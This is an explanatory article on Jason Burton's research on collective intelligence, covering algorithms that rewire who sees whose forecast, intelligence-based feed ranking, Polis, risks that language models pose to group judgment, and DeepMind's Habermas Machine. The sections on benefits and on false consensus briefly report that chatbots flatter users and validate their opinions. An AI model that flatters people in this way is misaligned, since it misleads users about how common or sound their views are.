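# Jason W. Burton's research agenda and governance proposals for language models in collective decision-making

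## Burton's work on group judgment before the 2024 article

Jason W. Burton is a psychologist at the University of Copenhagen who studies how groups reach accurate judgments and how software changes the judgments they reach. He earned his doctorate in psychology at Birkbeck, University of London, and joined Copenhagen Business School in 2022, according to his profile at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where he is also an associate research scientist. In 2024 he led a 28-author article on how large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) might affect collective intelligence. His earlier work concerned who hears whom when a group talks and which posts people see in a feed, and had little to do with language models.

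Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to achieve what its members could not achieve alone, which for Burton nearly always means a more accurate judgment. Groups can pursue it through aggregation, which combines many people's judgments, votes or opinions into one result, such as an average forecast, or through deliberation, in which people exchange reasons and information before the group decides. Real groups usually talk first and vote afterwards, and the two steps can interfere with each other. Averaging works well when people err independently, because their errors then tend to cancel, but people who have just talked to each other no longer err independently. Yet talking also spreads information, and past experiments had produced conflicting results on whether it makes the group's average more or less accurate.

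### The diversity prediction theorem

To make sense of the split, Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks*, start from a piece of algebra that they take from the social scientist Scott Page. Let θ be the true value, xᵢ the estimate of person i, and x̄ the average of all n estimates. Then

(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

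The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus diversity, which is the variance of the estimates around the group's average. Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group average, plus the difference between the group average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging it over everyone eliminates the cross term, because the differences from the group average add up to zero.

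Suppose the true value is 50 and three people make estimates before and after a discussion.

| | Estimates | Group average | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40, 50, 75 | 55 | 241.67 | 216.67 | 25 |
| After | 55, 60, 65 | 60 | 116.67 | 16.67 | 100 |

The discussion cut the average individual error by more than half, but it also removed nearly all the diversity, and the group's error quadrupled. Someone who looked only at individual error would call the discussion a success.

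Under the theorem, spreading the estimates further apart around the same average increases both terms on the right by the same amount and leaves the group's error unchanged. It therefore doesn't follow that groups should simply stay diverse. Losing diversity does harm when the average moves away from the truth in the process. Whether that happens depends on people's initial estimates and on who had more influence.

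*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022), which Burton co-wrote, helps explain when concentrated influence makes a group more accurate. Its model combines one influential person's estimate with the simple average of everybody's, and a single parameter sets that person's weight. If first estimates sit evenly around the truth, the extra weight only adds noise. But when people guess quantities, most guess low and a few guess enormously high, which pulls the average up. A randomly chosen leader is unlikely to be one of those few, so giving that leader more influence can bring the group's estimate closer to the truth. The team then reanalyzed four published experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. Groups with evenly shared influence had lower error than groups with concentrated influence where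 a bell curve described the first estimates better than a long-tailed curve did, and the reverse held where the long-tailed curve fitted better.

### Rewiring algorithms

If the pattern of influence matters this much, software could set it. Burton and three colleagues designed what they call rewiring algorithms, rules that change who sees whose estimate between rounds of discussion. None of the rules needs to know the right answer. The one they call "polarize" works like this in a group of 16 people who are each estimating a probability:

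1. Rank the 16 current estimates from lowest to highest.
2. Cut the incoming links to the people with the lowest and the highest estimate. These two no longer see anyone else's view, so nobody can talk them round.
3. Show the lowest estimate to the people ranked seventh and eighth, and the highest to those ranked ninth and tenth.
4. Let everyone revise, then rank the new estimates and repeat.

To keep diversity up, the rule is meant to have people in the middle, who would otherwise drift towards each other, hear from one end of the range or the other. A second rule, "mean-extreme", pulls outliers in. It takes the most extreme estimate on the same side of 50% as the group's average and shows it to the three people furthest out on the opposite side. The third, "scheduling", pairs people without regard to their estimates, so that nobody meets the same partner twice. The amount of information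 each person has heard can double with every round, so four rounds are enough, in principle, for information from all 16 people to reach everyone.

The team first tried the rules on simulated people. Each agent received some evidence, formed a probability from it by Bayes' rule, and then moved part of the way towards its neighbors' average in each of four rounds. Burton and colleagues ran this 500 times in each of nine settings that differed in how trustworthy the evidence was, and compared every rewired network with one that started out identical but never changed. Mean-extreme and scheduling reduced the group's error in every setting except the one where the evidence was so good that little error remained. Polarize increased the error. The agents were ideal reasoners whose average already leaned towards the truth, so an influential agent at the wrong extreme could only mislead those in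 the middle. When the researchers gave the agents a prejudice against the right answer, mean-extreme often did harm, and polarize helped more often, though only slightly.

In January 2021 the team turned to real people, recruiting 704 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and putting them into 44 networks of 16. Eleven networks ran under each rule, and 11 served as an unchanging control. Every network forecast ten events in the following weeks, among them the price of Bitcoin and whether the US would rejoin the Paris climate agreement. Participants gave a probability and a short reason, then saw their neighbors' answers and revised their own over four rounds. The score was the squared gap between the group's average probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time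 earns 0.25.

In the team's preregistered comparison, the rules made no detectable difference to final accuracy (p = 0.503). The control groups averaged 0.27, no better than they would have scored by always giving a noncommittal answer. Polarize groups scored 0.024 lower, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A second analysis, which the team had not registered, looked more promising. It measured how each group's error changed from its own first forecast. Error in the control groups rose by about 0.02 during discussion, while the change under polarize was 0.03 lower, which implies a small improvement (p = 0.044). The result held when the researchers allowed for differences between the ten events, but disappeared when they measured error as an absolute or square-root distance instead of a squared one. Since the study also had only 704 of its planned 1,280 participants, the result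 is only a hint worth following up. *Meet Your Social Media Mediator* (2021), a news item from one team member's institution, the University of Pittsburgh, reported both results: polarize groups improved on their own first forecasts, but in aggregate they were no more accurate than the control group. Burton's summary in a 2023 essay mentions only the improvement.

The participants seem to have had little special knowledge to share, which may be a bigger problem than the statistics. The groups landed on the right side of 50% in 228 of 440 forecasts, or 51.8%. All 44 groups were right about the S&P 500 and only two were right about Joe Biden's approval rating, so accuracy depended far more on the question than on the algorithm. A rule for routing information can't help much when people have no special knowledge to share.

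To explain why polarize had failed in simulation but may have done best with humans, the team ran new simulations that started from the real first estimates in the 54 estimation tasks from the earlier experiments. Averaged over all the tasks, the three rules and the unchanging network performed almost equally well, but the best rule for each task depended on how skewed the first estimates were. Mean-extreme had the lowest error on the 31 most skewed tasks, polarize on 15 with little skew, and scheduling on eight in between. The unchanging network was best on none. Polarize raised error on the very skewed tasks, and mean-extreme raised it on the even ones. The human forecasters had begun with fairly even estimates, which would suit polarize.

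This suggests that a group could collect first estimates, measure their skew, and pick the rule before anyone talks. The procedure would work for one-off events, where nobody has a track record. But it comes from simulated conversations and explains a result the team already had. The team did not test it on new human groups, and the paper does not recommend using these particular rules.

### The Knight Institute essay

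By September 2023 Burton had extended the idea from small networks to social media. His essay *Algorithmic Amplification for Collective Intelligence*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, begins with the point that no one can read everything online, so people depend on algorithms to choose for them. Platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement (likes, replies, watch time) because engagement is a proxy for revenue. Burton grants that people often get value from what they engage with, but negative, divisive and false posts also attract attention, and he cites studies linking each kind to wide sharing.

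In the essay, Burton calls the evidence on whether ranking harms people's reasoning indecisive, and notes that American polarization was growing decades before Facebook. He also cites a review of 496 articles that associated internet and social media use with more exposure to misinformation and less trust, but also with more political knowledge and participation. His case against engagement ranking therefore rests mainly on the fact that it wasn't designed to inform people. He would rather change the ranking than rely on fact-checks and media-literacy lessons, which leave its design unchanged and demand still more of users' attention.

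What should replace engagement? Promoting accurate posts sounds obvious, but often nobody yet knows what is accurate, least of all in forecasting. Promoting people with good track records fails for the same sort of reason, as few users have one. Burton proposes "intelligence metrics", measures of whether a post is likely to change particular users' beliefs in a way that makes the group more accurate. A platform might compute them from several kinds of data:

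- the distance between the poster's stated forecast and the reader's
- wording, since accurate forecasters tend to use terms such as "however" and refer to comparable past cases
- votes, where one camp upvotes a post that the other camp has seen and ignored
- the network itself, for instance whether a post comes from a small, separate cluster of users

Burton calls ordering a feed by such measures intelligence-based ranking. In a pilot with 49 people, the post with the most engagement was an insult about Biden's age. One of the top posts on the intelligence metric pointed out that Biden's approval had been falling steadily since he took office. The metric here counted upvotes from the opposing camp plus passes from the reader's own camp. It detects that a camp has overlooked something, but people also overlook falsehoods, so a rumor that one side upvotes and the other scrolls past would score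 just as well. Only an experiment can show whether overlooked posts improve beliefs on average.

Burton planned an experiment in two parts. In the first, participants state numerical beliefs on six topics, three with a checkable answer and three without, and vote on 12 posts about each. Their votes supply the metrics for ranking the posts. In the second, new participants see three posts per topic, selected by one of four randomly assigned methods: engagement, intelligence, a random draw, or bridging-based ranking, which favors posts that opposed groups both approve of. Comparing participants' beliefs before and after they see the posts isolates the effect of the ranking. The finished study appeared in 2026, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports partial support for intelligence-based ranking, with effects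 that varied by topic.

### Polis and the civic platforms

Burton would also build such algorithms into civic platforms, sites that people visit to deliberate or forecast, and doesn't think the algorithms have to suit Facebook or Twitter. His main example of a civic platform is *Polis*, open-source software from the Computational Democracy Project. Participants write statements of under 140 characters on a topic and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but there are no reply threads.

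Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software processes the votes. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills the gaps with each statement's average vote and drops anyone who voted fewer than seven times. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing many columns into a few, to place the participants on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering method to sort them into two to five opinion groups. For each statement, the software estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies those shares to get a score for "group-aware consensus".

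Multiplying the groups' levels of support protects minorities. If one group has 80% of the participants and another has 20%, a statement supported by 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one has 76% support overall but scores only 0.18. A statement supported by 60% of each group scores 0.36 and ranks higher. Polis also selects which statement a person sees next, favoring those that win agreement, help locate people on the map, or are new and have few votes.

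Taiwan's government used Polis in 2015 in a public consultation on Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part and split into a camp for Uber and a camp against it, but both camps wanted liability insurance for drivers and fair regulation. Burton presents Taiwan as a success for ranking that seeks consensus instead of engagement. The Uber consultation doesn't quite support this, because Small and colleagues mention that Polis did not yet have its system for choosing which statements to show. The common ground came from the voting and the map. Agreement is also a different goal from accuracy, since Polis can find what both camps accept without anyone checking whether it is true.

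Burton addresses this tension as one of the objections to his agenda. He agrees that deliberation has value as a process that includes people and makes decisions legitimate, and that a ranking tuned for accuracy might exclude some of them. Tuning for consensus instead might bury a fact that only one side acknowledges. He leaves open how to weigh the two. A related objection is that collective intelligence includes qualities other than accuracy, such as creativity. He replies that accuracy is easier to measure, which is a fair reason to start there.

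Sceptics also doubt that ordinary people can deliberate well. Burton answers that mental shortcuts often work well outside the laboratory, and that people who reason poorly alone can still reach good judgments together, for instance by asking awkward questions. The forecasters' results in his own experiment are a reason for caution about this answer. He responds to the charge that every ranking manipulates users by pointing out that every feed needs some algorithm. Even showing the newest posts first is a rule, and frequent posters can exploit it. Civic platforms can at least publish their rules, and users could choose among them.

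It is still unclear why any company would adopt this. Burton's argument that good corporate behavior brings commercial rewards is weak. His better suggestion is that small, purpose-built platforms or outside suppliers of ranking software could go first. He also disputes the assumption that users would enjoy the alternatives less, and newer evidence partly supports him. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week field experiment in which 2,000 American partisans on the social network Bluesky used one of three custom feeds. The two feeds that did not rank by engagement showed people less contentious content and still gave them a positive experience. One of these feeds showed the newest posts first, the rule Burton had dismissed, and neither used intelligence-based ranking.

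## The 2024 article's account of language models and its research questions

The article began at a research retreat in Berlin in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Burton recalled in a 2024 interview that five or six people at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development formed a working group on language models and collective intelligence, then sought out others who were thinking about the same topic. The article had 28 authors when *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in September 2024. Most came from universities and research institutes, but the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models* (2024) also lists Google DeepMind, the British innovation charity Nesta and the Collective Intelligence Project in San Francisco among the participating institutes.

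According to its abstract, *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) brings these perspectives together to identify benefits, risks, policy considerations and open questions. Much of the evidence bearing on its claims came later.

The working group had started from three views of a language model. A model is a product of collective intelligence because developers build it from text that many people wrote. It can also aid collective intelligence, for instance by summarizing a long debate, or threaten it if people come to rely on the model instead of each other.

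### Is a language model an aggregation mechanism?

In the interview, Burton stated a fairly strong version of the first view. He called a language model a new aggregation mechanism and compared querying one to a distilled form of crowdsourcing.

The pooling happens in two stages. Developers first train the model on text from the web to predict each next word from the preceding words. Every wrong prediction shifts the model's parameters slightly, so that continuations many writers have used become more probable. The theoretical paper *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats each sentence m as a sample from the output of a whole society, and training as fitting a distribution p_LM(m) to the distribution p(m) of such sentences. In the second stage, people pick the reply they prefer from each pair. Developers typically fit a score r to these choices, so that the probability of preferring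 reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), and then adjust the model to earn higher scores.

Both stages combine many people's contributions into one result, so the label fits loosely. But they share very little of what makes an average accurate. An average weights each person equally, while training weights text, so a person who posts daily counts for far more than one who posts twice a year, and a person who never writes online doesn't count at all. Web authors also copy each other, so their errors may not cancel. The raters in the second stage choose the reply they like, which may not be the true one.

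A language model's output also differs from an average. Suppose 60 web pages list a quantity as 40 and another 40 pages list it as 90, for an average of 60. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would answer 40 six times in ten and 90 the other four times, but never 60. If its operator set it to give only the most likely answer, it would always answer 40.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't add more people's views. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) points out that independent repeated answers to a yes-or-no question converge on the model's own probability of answering yes. If that probability is 0.7, a thousand queries will yield about 700 yeses, whatever share of the public agrees. Burton's claim explains where a model's answers come from, but it gives no reason to trust them as one might trust the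 average of a thousand independent people.

### The benefits and the "third track"

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development lists mostly practical benefits. Translation and writing assistance let people from different backgrounds join a discussion on more equal terms. Models can speed up the search for ideas, bring information into a debate, summarize opinions and look for common ground. Burton added that a company wanting product ideas could query a model almost instantly instead of recruiting a crowd. He also uses models to criticize his arguments, though he has to ask for honest criticism because they tend to agree with him. He warned that if raters reward agreement, models may get worse at criticism and people may need different models for different jobs.

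Burton was also excited about using language models for mediation. Bringing more people into a discussion adds knowledge and spreads responsibility for the outcome, but it also adds noise. A model that condenses what people say might reduce that noise without excluding anyone.

What the group needs from such a model depends on the kind of question. Much of Burton's research concerns numerical estimates and forecasts, which a researcher can average, but this doesn't work for written opinions on a subject like immigration policy, where there may also be no correct answer to check them against. In such cases, Burton said, the group wants a document that people with different perspectives can agree on, and that identifies disagreements as well as agreements so that people can go on discussing them. He pointed to his co-author Michiel Bakker's work on models fine-tuned for consensus. This line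 of research includes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements a group with differing opinions can endorse.

Burton's larger hope was to strengthen the link between public debate and elected officials. He borrowed a two-track picture of public debate from the political scientist Hélène Landemore, who draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Elected officials debate and decide on one track, while everybody argues freely on the other, in coffee shops or online, and the best arguments should reach the officials. Burton thinks this link has weakened, and that civic platforms such as Polis could become a "third track" between the two. He didn't explain what would make officials listen, and they could easily ignore even a better summary of public opinion.

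### Fewer contributions to shared knowledge

Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where the answers remained for others to use. When they ask a chatbot instead, they leave no public answer for the next person. Hila (2024) raises a philosophical version of this worry in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, arguing that models pass on information whose grounds people have already established, and that people who rely on the models may stop establishing grounds themselves.

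In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed over two million Stack Overflow questions from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. They used an AI classifier to sort a sample of 54,600 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total to about 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from topics the site already covered extensively. AI developers had trained models on that material, so one would expect chatbots to replace the site there.

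These figures are shares, so they show which questions went missing but not how many. Earlier studies estimated the overall fall at 14% and 25%. The loss may matter less than it seems, because the archive had probably already answered many of the basic questions.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, found a different pattern on Reddit. They compared 26 communities that give factual advice, such as on law or personal finance, with 90 hobby communities where a chatbot is a poor substitute. Between December 2021 to May 2022 and the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. AI detectors gave no sign that machine-written posts were masking a drop in human ones.

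The pair also reran the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because Reddit's communities had been diverging for years. This casts doubt on any estimate that lacks a comparison group from the same months. Their own result is limited because the main comparison covers only ChatGPT's first six months and, by their calculation, the design could reliably detect only a fall of about 14% or more. The much tighter bound of 3.4% is partly due to the estimate having come out positive.

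For Wikipedia, the best measurement is of readership. Google began placing AI-written summaries above its search results in the United States in May 2024, but not yet in Germany or France. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this difference to compare about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw the summaries is probably larger. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which the summaries increased the number of comments on Reddit by 12%, so they don't hurt every site.

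Wikipedia doesn't necessarily lose editors when it loses readers. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to write encyclopedia articles and compared them with the real ones. New, popular articles that the model could imitate well lost views relative to those it couldn't. They also received about seven fewer edits a month relative to the hard-to-imitate articles, but this estimate is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, and the gap arose largely because editing increased on the hard-to-imitate articles. Present evidence shows that the risk is real for technical questions that a model answers easily, but doesn't establish it for Wikipedia's supply of editors.

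### Homogenization

Burton explains homogenization by saying that when everyone uses the same language model, it is as if they were all consulting the same person. People prompt models differently, but he noted that groups using them still produced more similar work in experiments. He also noted that only a few companies supply the models.

In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than that of people working alone, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity estimate is based on only six comparisons.

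A newer experiment by Dong and Yakura (2026), *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, helps show where the loss occurs. They asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from a model, and some thought of their own metaphor and had the model help explain it. The researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its similarity to the center of all the others on the same topic. Higher values mean the metaphors are more alike.

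| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI refines the writer's own idea | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Non-native speakers produced the most varied metaphors, but most of that advantage disappeared when the model supplied the ideas. Refinement had no detectable effect on the metaphors (p = 0.516), although the explanations became more similar in style.

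Such measures require careful interpretation. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, describes an earlier analysis in which technical sites seemed to converge after ChatGPT, but only because their answers had grown longer and a popular similarity measure tracks length. Dong and Yakura's measure is of the same type.

Opinions may behave differently from metaphors. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. After the policy chats, the spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas it should have shrunk if the models were pulling everyone towards the same view. In earlier studies, people who deliberated with each other on the same proposals had moved closer together. The difference from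 the control group was not significant (p = 0.07), so the safest reading is that one ten-minute chat does not homogenize opinion, though years of daily use might.

None of these experiments shows that groups became less accurate. The diversity prediction theorem concerns estimates of a true value, and there is no true value against which to measure a metaphor or a policy preference.

### False consensus

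The third risk is that people wrongly come to believe that most others agree. Burton worries that models, which learn from what is available online, may leave out minority views and so give readers this impression. A related phenomenon is pluralistic ignorance, in which people go along with a norm they privately dislike because they think everyone else accepts it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) cites the classic case, a 1993 study of college students who overestimated how comfortable their peers were with drinking.

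There is decent evidence that language models underrepresent minority opinions in summaries. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Language models summarized the opinions, and a separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. People who saw themselves as a minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Opinions that software identified as having unusual reasoning scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower, though most of them came from people who didn't see themselves as a minority. Randomly chosen groups differed by at most 0.002.

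The bias is consistent but small, and the scoring model's ratings correlate only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). The average gap could be small even if a summary drops an important objection entirely.

Models can also hide disagreement about what words mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a model settles on one meaning of a contested term without the argument that people would have had about it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

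It is less clear whether readers then overestimate agreement. In the experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who met a majority of agreeing AI agents changed their minds fastest and furthest on factual questions. Their shifts on questions of value were smaller and less consistent. This shows that apparent agreement persuades people, but not that it gives them a mistaken belief about what other people think.

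Flattery could also produce such a belief. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), one study found that flattering chatbots validate users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do. Someone who always hears agreement may assume that their view is common. Because flattery would strengthen the opinions people already hold, false consensus could grow without homogenization.

### The research questions

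The Lamarr Institute's *How Large Language Models Affect Social Collaboration* lists open questions from the article, the first of which is how to preserve diverse and minority perspectives when people work with models. Dong and Yakura's experiment suggests a partial answer, which is for people to come up with the ideas and use the model to help with the wording. But independent raters found writers more creative when the model had supplied the ideas, so individuals have a reason to choose the method that makes the group's output less varied. Non-native speakers who worked with the model in their own language were an exception, as they benefited individually and kept the group's output more varied. This supports the article's optimism about translation, but only 84 people chose that option, and Dong and Yakura treat the comparison as exploratory.

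Another question is how to assign credit and accountability when people and models produce something together. Suppose a model drafts a statement from 40 residents' comments, the residents endorse it, and it turns out to contain a serious error. The developer, the organizer and the residents all contributed, as did the unknown people who wrote the training text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that institutions usually settle contested meanings through procedures with traceable reasoning and identifiable authors, so that people can appeal. A model's draft has neither, and experiments alone can't determine who should be accountable for it.

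The article also discusses using models to simulate human groups, which would let researchers test a way of deliberating without recruiting participants. Later evidence is discouraging. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each participant's initial answer to a matching AI agent. In comparisons that accounted for participants who never spoke, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the humans, and their consensus was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

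Agents given more realistic identities still vary too little. Dong and Yakura built a simulated writer from each participant's background, and their best model reached only 75.3% of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI. Raising the randomness of a weaker model's output produced more variety, but one word in seven was gibberish. Simulated survey respondents in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) also varied too little within social groups, to the point of erasing minority views. Models can also exaggerate differences between groups. In *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025), older GPT-3.5 models produced false disagreements between men and women over claims such as "A circle is round".

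Longer conversations don't restore the variety either. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had groups of models converse for up to 1,000 rounds. The vocabulary kept growing while the range of meanings stayed narrow, and the conversations were less varied than Reddit threads of equal length on the same topics. None of 13 remedies, including mixing models from different companies, reliably helped.

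These experiments suggest that models get the spread of answers wrong, though a simulation might still predict a group's average answer. The spread matters because the effect of a discussion depends on how far apart people start and who influences whom. Anyone who wants to replace human groups with simulated ones would first have to test some human groups and compare the range of outcomes.

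## Experiments on AI-assisted deliberation by Bakker and other co-authors

Michiel Bakker's consensus models are language models that draft text for a human group to judge, rather than standing in for the group. Burton said he would like to see more work in this direction. Bakker, who works at Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote Burton's article, but his project is separate and began earlier. Its first results appeared in 2022, before the Berlin retreat.

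### Writing a statement for people who disagree

Developers usually fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job) on ratings pooled from many people, as if everyone wanted the same thing. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) instead tried to predict what each person would accept. They used Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and 2,922 questions about British public life, such as whether to renationalise the railways. Across training and testing, 3,211 people took part in 746 groups.

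Members of a group first wrote their opinions, and the model drafted statements from them. The members then rated the drafts for quality and for how much they agreed with them. The researchers fine-tuned the drafting model on the drafts with high quality ratings, ignoring agreement at this step so that the drafts would keep a range of positions. They used the agreement ratings to train a second model, a reward model, which takes a question, one person's opinion and a statement, and scores how likely that person is to agree with the statement.

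In use, the first model drafts 16 statements and the reward model scores each of them for each member. Someone still has to decide how to combine the members' scores. Bakker and colleagues took a family of formulas from welfare economics, in which uᵢ is person i's score, n is the number of people and α sets how much extra weight low scores get:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, which the team calls utilitarian. The formula is undefined when α is 1, but its limit there is the geometric mean. As α grows towards infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The team names this last rule after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged arrangements by how the worst-off person fares.

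| Statement | Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 1 | 6.33 | 4.33 | 1 |
| B | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 5.65 | 5 |

Two people love A and one rejects it. A ranks higher by the average, but B ranks higher under the other two rules. The ranking switches at an α of about 0.4, so even moderate concern for the unhappy member changes the result.

In practice, the choice of formula made no reliable difference. When groups rated statements chosen under each of the three rules, no rule did best by its own standard. Only one difference was unlikely to be due to chance, and it was the opposite of what the rules were meant to produce. Statements chosen by the average pleased the least satisfied member more than statements chosen for that member's benefit. The team suspects that the average was already picking statements with few strong opponents. A model trained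 to write compromises may seldom produce a statement like A.

Participants preferred the model's statements to those of an ordinary prompted Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member 65% of the time, although members hadn't written those opinions to please the group. In 41% of cases where members had started on different sides, everyone agreed at least "somewhat" with one or more of the statements.

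To test whether people just liked well-written text, the team secretly left one or two members' opinions out of some drafts. The excluded members agreed with these drafts less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The statements therefore appealed to people partly because of the particular opinions they were based on.

### How the Habermas Machine works

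The team developed this model into the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, presented in the journal *Science*. A group, usually of five, takes about 15 minutes over each question:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The drafting model turns the opinions into many candidate group statements.
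3. The reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A simulated election combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement. The machine does this several times to give the group a few to choose from.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and a real election picks the winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and the group votes again.
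7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both kinds of election use the Schulze method, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. The method compares statements two at a time and counts how many people rank each above the other. A statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no statement does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then traces chains of victories from each statement to each rival and measures a chain's strength by its weakest victory. The winner is the statement whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

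The Schulze method suits a language model that produces many near-copies of the same idea. Suppose three members of a group prefer a proposal that appears in three wordings, and two prefer a rival. If each member had one vote, the three might each pick a different wording, and the rival would win with two votes. Under the Schulze method, the rival loses to each wording by three to two.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for replacing scores with rankings. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. But rankings discard real differences in intensity. In the example above, two of the three people rank A over B, so A wins the election, and the third person's strong objection counts for no more than a mild one. The third person has the best chance of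 being heard in the critique.

In one case from the LessWrong explainer, a group discussed compulsory voting. The winning statement was mainly against it and suggested that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea no member had proposed. Four of the five members ended up opposing fines for non-voters. The fifth, who still dissented, had stopped taking part by the second round. An AI mediator that offers new ideas can help a group break a deadlock, but the members may then be endorsing the machine's idea rather than a summary of their own.

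### What the 2024 experiments found

In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and chose the machine's 56% of the time.

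The machine had a modest advantage over the human mediators, who were new to the job. The comparison covered only first drafts because the human mediators had no critique stage. The machine wrote longer statements, about 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed its statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less influenced by the writer's own opinion, but saw no difference in whether they summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

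The critiques seem to have improved the statements. In the main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favor a text just because they have worked on it, so the team ran 50 more groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received them for only some of the revised statements. Members ranked those statements higher than the ones revised without critiques.

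The researchers measured division by asking everyone before and after whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high", then taking the gap between the percentages on each side. A group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one of the three main samples the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. But participants said their view had come closer to the group's in only 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

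In a further 75 groups, people read and rated each other's written opinions but saw no group statement, and their division did not shrink. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation did more to reduce division than exposure to other views. This seems right, but people in the comparison groups didn't talk to each other, so the result doesn't show that AI mediation works better than live discussion. The effect also doesn't seem to require AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won.

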